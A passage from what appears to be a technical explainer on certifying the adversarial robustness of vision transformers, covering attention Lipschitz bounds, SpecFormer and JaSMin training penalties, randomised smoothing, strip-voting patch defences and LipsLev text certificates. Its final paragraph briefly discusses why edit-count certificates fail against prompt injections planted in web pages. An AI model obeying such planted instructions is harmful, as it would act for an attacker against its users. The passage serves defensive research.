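| Equally to the same two tokens | 0.5 | 9.9 | 18,922 |

Concentration can therefore make the layer either less or more sensitive. It makes softmax respond less to changes in its inputs, but if every token concentrates on the same one, a change to that token's value spreads to the whole image. These two effects help explain an apparent disagreement. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention is most sensitive when a single token receives all the weight, whereas Yudin and colleagues find that such concentration lowers their bound. The first finding fits the $\lVert P\rVert$ term, and the second fits the softmax term.

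In the same invented head, the bound by Castin and colleagues is about 4,700 whatever the attention pattern. The newer bound is tighter in three of the four cases and looser for the tie. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Yudin and colleagues found their bound much tighter than earlier ones across the heads and layers of ViT-Large, a bigger ViT, partly because it uses more information about each input.

That information also limits what the bound can certify. A safe radius requires a limit that holds at every point an attacker could reach, and the attention weights can change between those points. For example, the softmax factor is about 0.002 when two tokens have weights of 0.999 and 0.001, but it rises to 0.5 if the attacker can make their scores equal.

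### A valid bound can be useless

Hu and colleagues based SpecFormer, a method for training more robust vision transformers, on another local bound. For $N$ tokens in an input $X_0$ and perturbations no longer than $\delta_0$, it limits the constant to

$$N(N+1)\bigl(\lVert X_0\rVert_F+\delta_0\bigr)^2\Bigl(\lVert W_V\rVert\lVert W_Q\rVert\lVert W_K\rVert+\lVert W_V\rVert\Bigr),$$

where $\lVert X_0\rVert_F$ is the combined length of all the token vectors. As printed, the formula can't hold for inputs very close to zero. There the right side shrinks towards zero, but the layer still passes on an average of the values, so its constant is about $\lVert W_V\rVert$. At ordinary token sizes the bound has the opposite problem and is far too high.

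With 197 tokens, the factor $N(N+1)$ alone is 39,006. In the invented ViT-Base head, the full bound is about 12 billion. Even if this head were the entire classifier, a margin of 3 would give a safe radius of about $2\times10^{-10}$, while each token has a length of 27.7. The bound by Castin and colleagues would raise the radius to only 0.0005. A bound for the complete network would multiply such constants over 12 attention layers.

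### Does penalising large weights improve robustness?

SpecFormer doesn't use its bound to certify anything. The formula contains the stretch factors of the three weight matrices, also called their largest singular values, so Hu and colleagues add a penalty on these to the ordinary training loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\Bigl(\lVert W_Q\rVert^2+\lVert W_K\rVert^2+\lVert W_V\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

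The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, which allows the stretch factor to be estimated with little computation. One round per training step is enough because the matrices change slowly. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary ViT.

Only experiments can show whether this makes a model more robust. Hu and colleagues report large gains, but Yudin and colleagues found only small ones when they repeated the test. They also tested JaSMin, their own penalty on the softmax derivative, which pushes each row's largest weight either towards 1 or towards a low value. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of ViT-Base on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 2/255. The two groups ran their attacks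 differently, so the figures are comparable only within each group.

| Tested by | Model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Ordinary | 78.24 | 14.14 | 5.91 |
| | SpecFormer | 85.73 | 27.48 | 6.58 |
| Yudin and colleagues | Ordinary | 91.05 | 27.47 | 2.10 |
| | SpecFormer | 90.06 | 28.08 | 3.05 |
| | JaSMin | 88.83 | 32.58 | 3.62 |

In the original test, SpecFormer nearly doubled accuracy under PGD but added less than one point under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. The ordinary model in that test was also much less accurate on clean images than the one in the rerun. Some of the reported benefit may therefore have come from better training of a weak baseline. On the full ImageNet dataset, Hu and colleagues reported a gain of only 0.8 points under PGD, from 10.79% to 11.59%.

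Results with adversarial training were mixed. With perturbations limited to 8/255, SpecFormer raised ViT-Base's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.27% to 48.80% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 26.14% to 22.80% on CIFAR-100. Some figures for smaller models are hard to interpret. For example, an ordinary ViT-Small scored 46.32% under AutoAttack and 35.49% under PGD, although AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD within the same limit.

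Yudin and colleagues also measured how strongly their trained CIFAR-100 models magnified small changes around each test image. SpecFormer's penalty barely changed the average magnification, while JaSMin's reduced it considerably. Yet the JaSMin model's accuracy under AutoAttack was only 3.62%. Lower sensitivity at the test images evidently gave little protection against changes as large as an attacker could make.

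### Smoothing the answer instead of the attention

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the label that the model gives most often, without changing the model's layers. Attention smoothing has a similar name but works differently. It raises the softmax temperature, which changes the layers and guarantees nothing about the label the model gives.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model gives the winning label to a share $p$ of all noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. The majority label then can't change for any perturbation with an $L_2$ length below

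$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. The formula describes the worst case, a flat boundary between two labels, because no other shape of boundary allows a shorter attack with the same $p$. If the boundary is at distance $r$ from the image, a share $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of the noisy copies stays on the image's side of it. Setting this share equal to $p$ gives the radius.

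This guarantee needs no bound on attention or on any other layer, so it works for any classifier. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is 1.16. Changing every color value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.52, which is outside that radius.

The share $p$ also has to be estimated from a limited number of copies. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. Each classification then takes 1,000 runs of the model, and the model has to work well on noisy images. The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so a wrong label can be certified too.

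### Certificates against patches

A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so a guarantee within a small $L_2$ radius gives little protection. Certified patch defences instead rely on the patch covering only a limited area. In one design, the model classifies many copies of the image, each showing only a narrow vertical strip, and outputs the most common label.

An image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips of width 19 if one starts at each horizontal position and strips wrap round at the edge. The classifier's prediction on each strip counts as one vote. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most $32+19-1=50$ strips. In the worst case, all 50 votes move from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 100. A result of 150 votes to 40 is therefore safe wherever the patch lies and whatever it contains. A result of 130 to 60 has no certificate, even if no known attack can overturn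 it.

ARMRO also hides parts of an image, but it chooses them by their attention weights, which the attacker can influence. The voting design fixes the strips in advance, so the attacker can't affect which votes leave out the patch. Even if the patch captures all the attention within a strip, it changes only that strip's vote.

Vision transformers suit this method because they can leave out the tokens of hidden patches. A 19-pixel strip touches at most three of the 14 columns of patches, or 42 of the 196 patches. With the CLS token, each attention map then has 1,849 weights instead of 38,809. However, the model must recognise objects from narrow strips, which can reduce accuracy on clean images.

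### Certificates for text

A certificate for text can count edits instead of measuring the length of a perturbation. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a 2024 method that limits how much a text classifier's scores can change with each character inserted, deleted or replaced. If the top label's score is far enough ahead of the others, a certain number of edits is guaranteed not to change the label. LipsLev uses convolutional classifiers, so its guarantee doesn't apply to a transformer's attention layers.

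Such a guarantee is more useful against misspellings than against prompt injections. A planted instruction of 60 characters counts as 60 edits, and an attacker who controls a web page can add far more. A language model that writes free text also has no fixed set of labels from which to calculate a margin.
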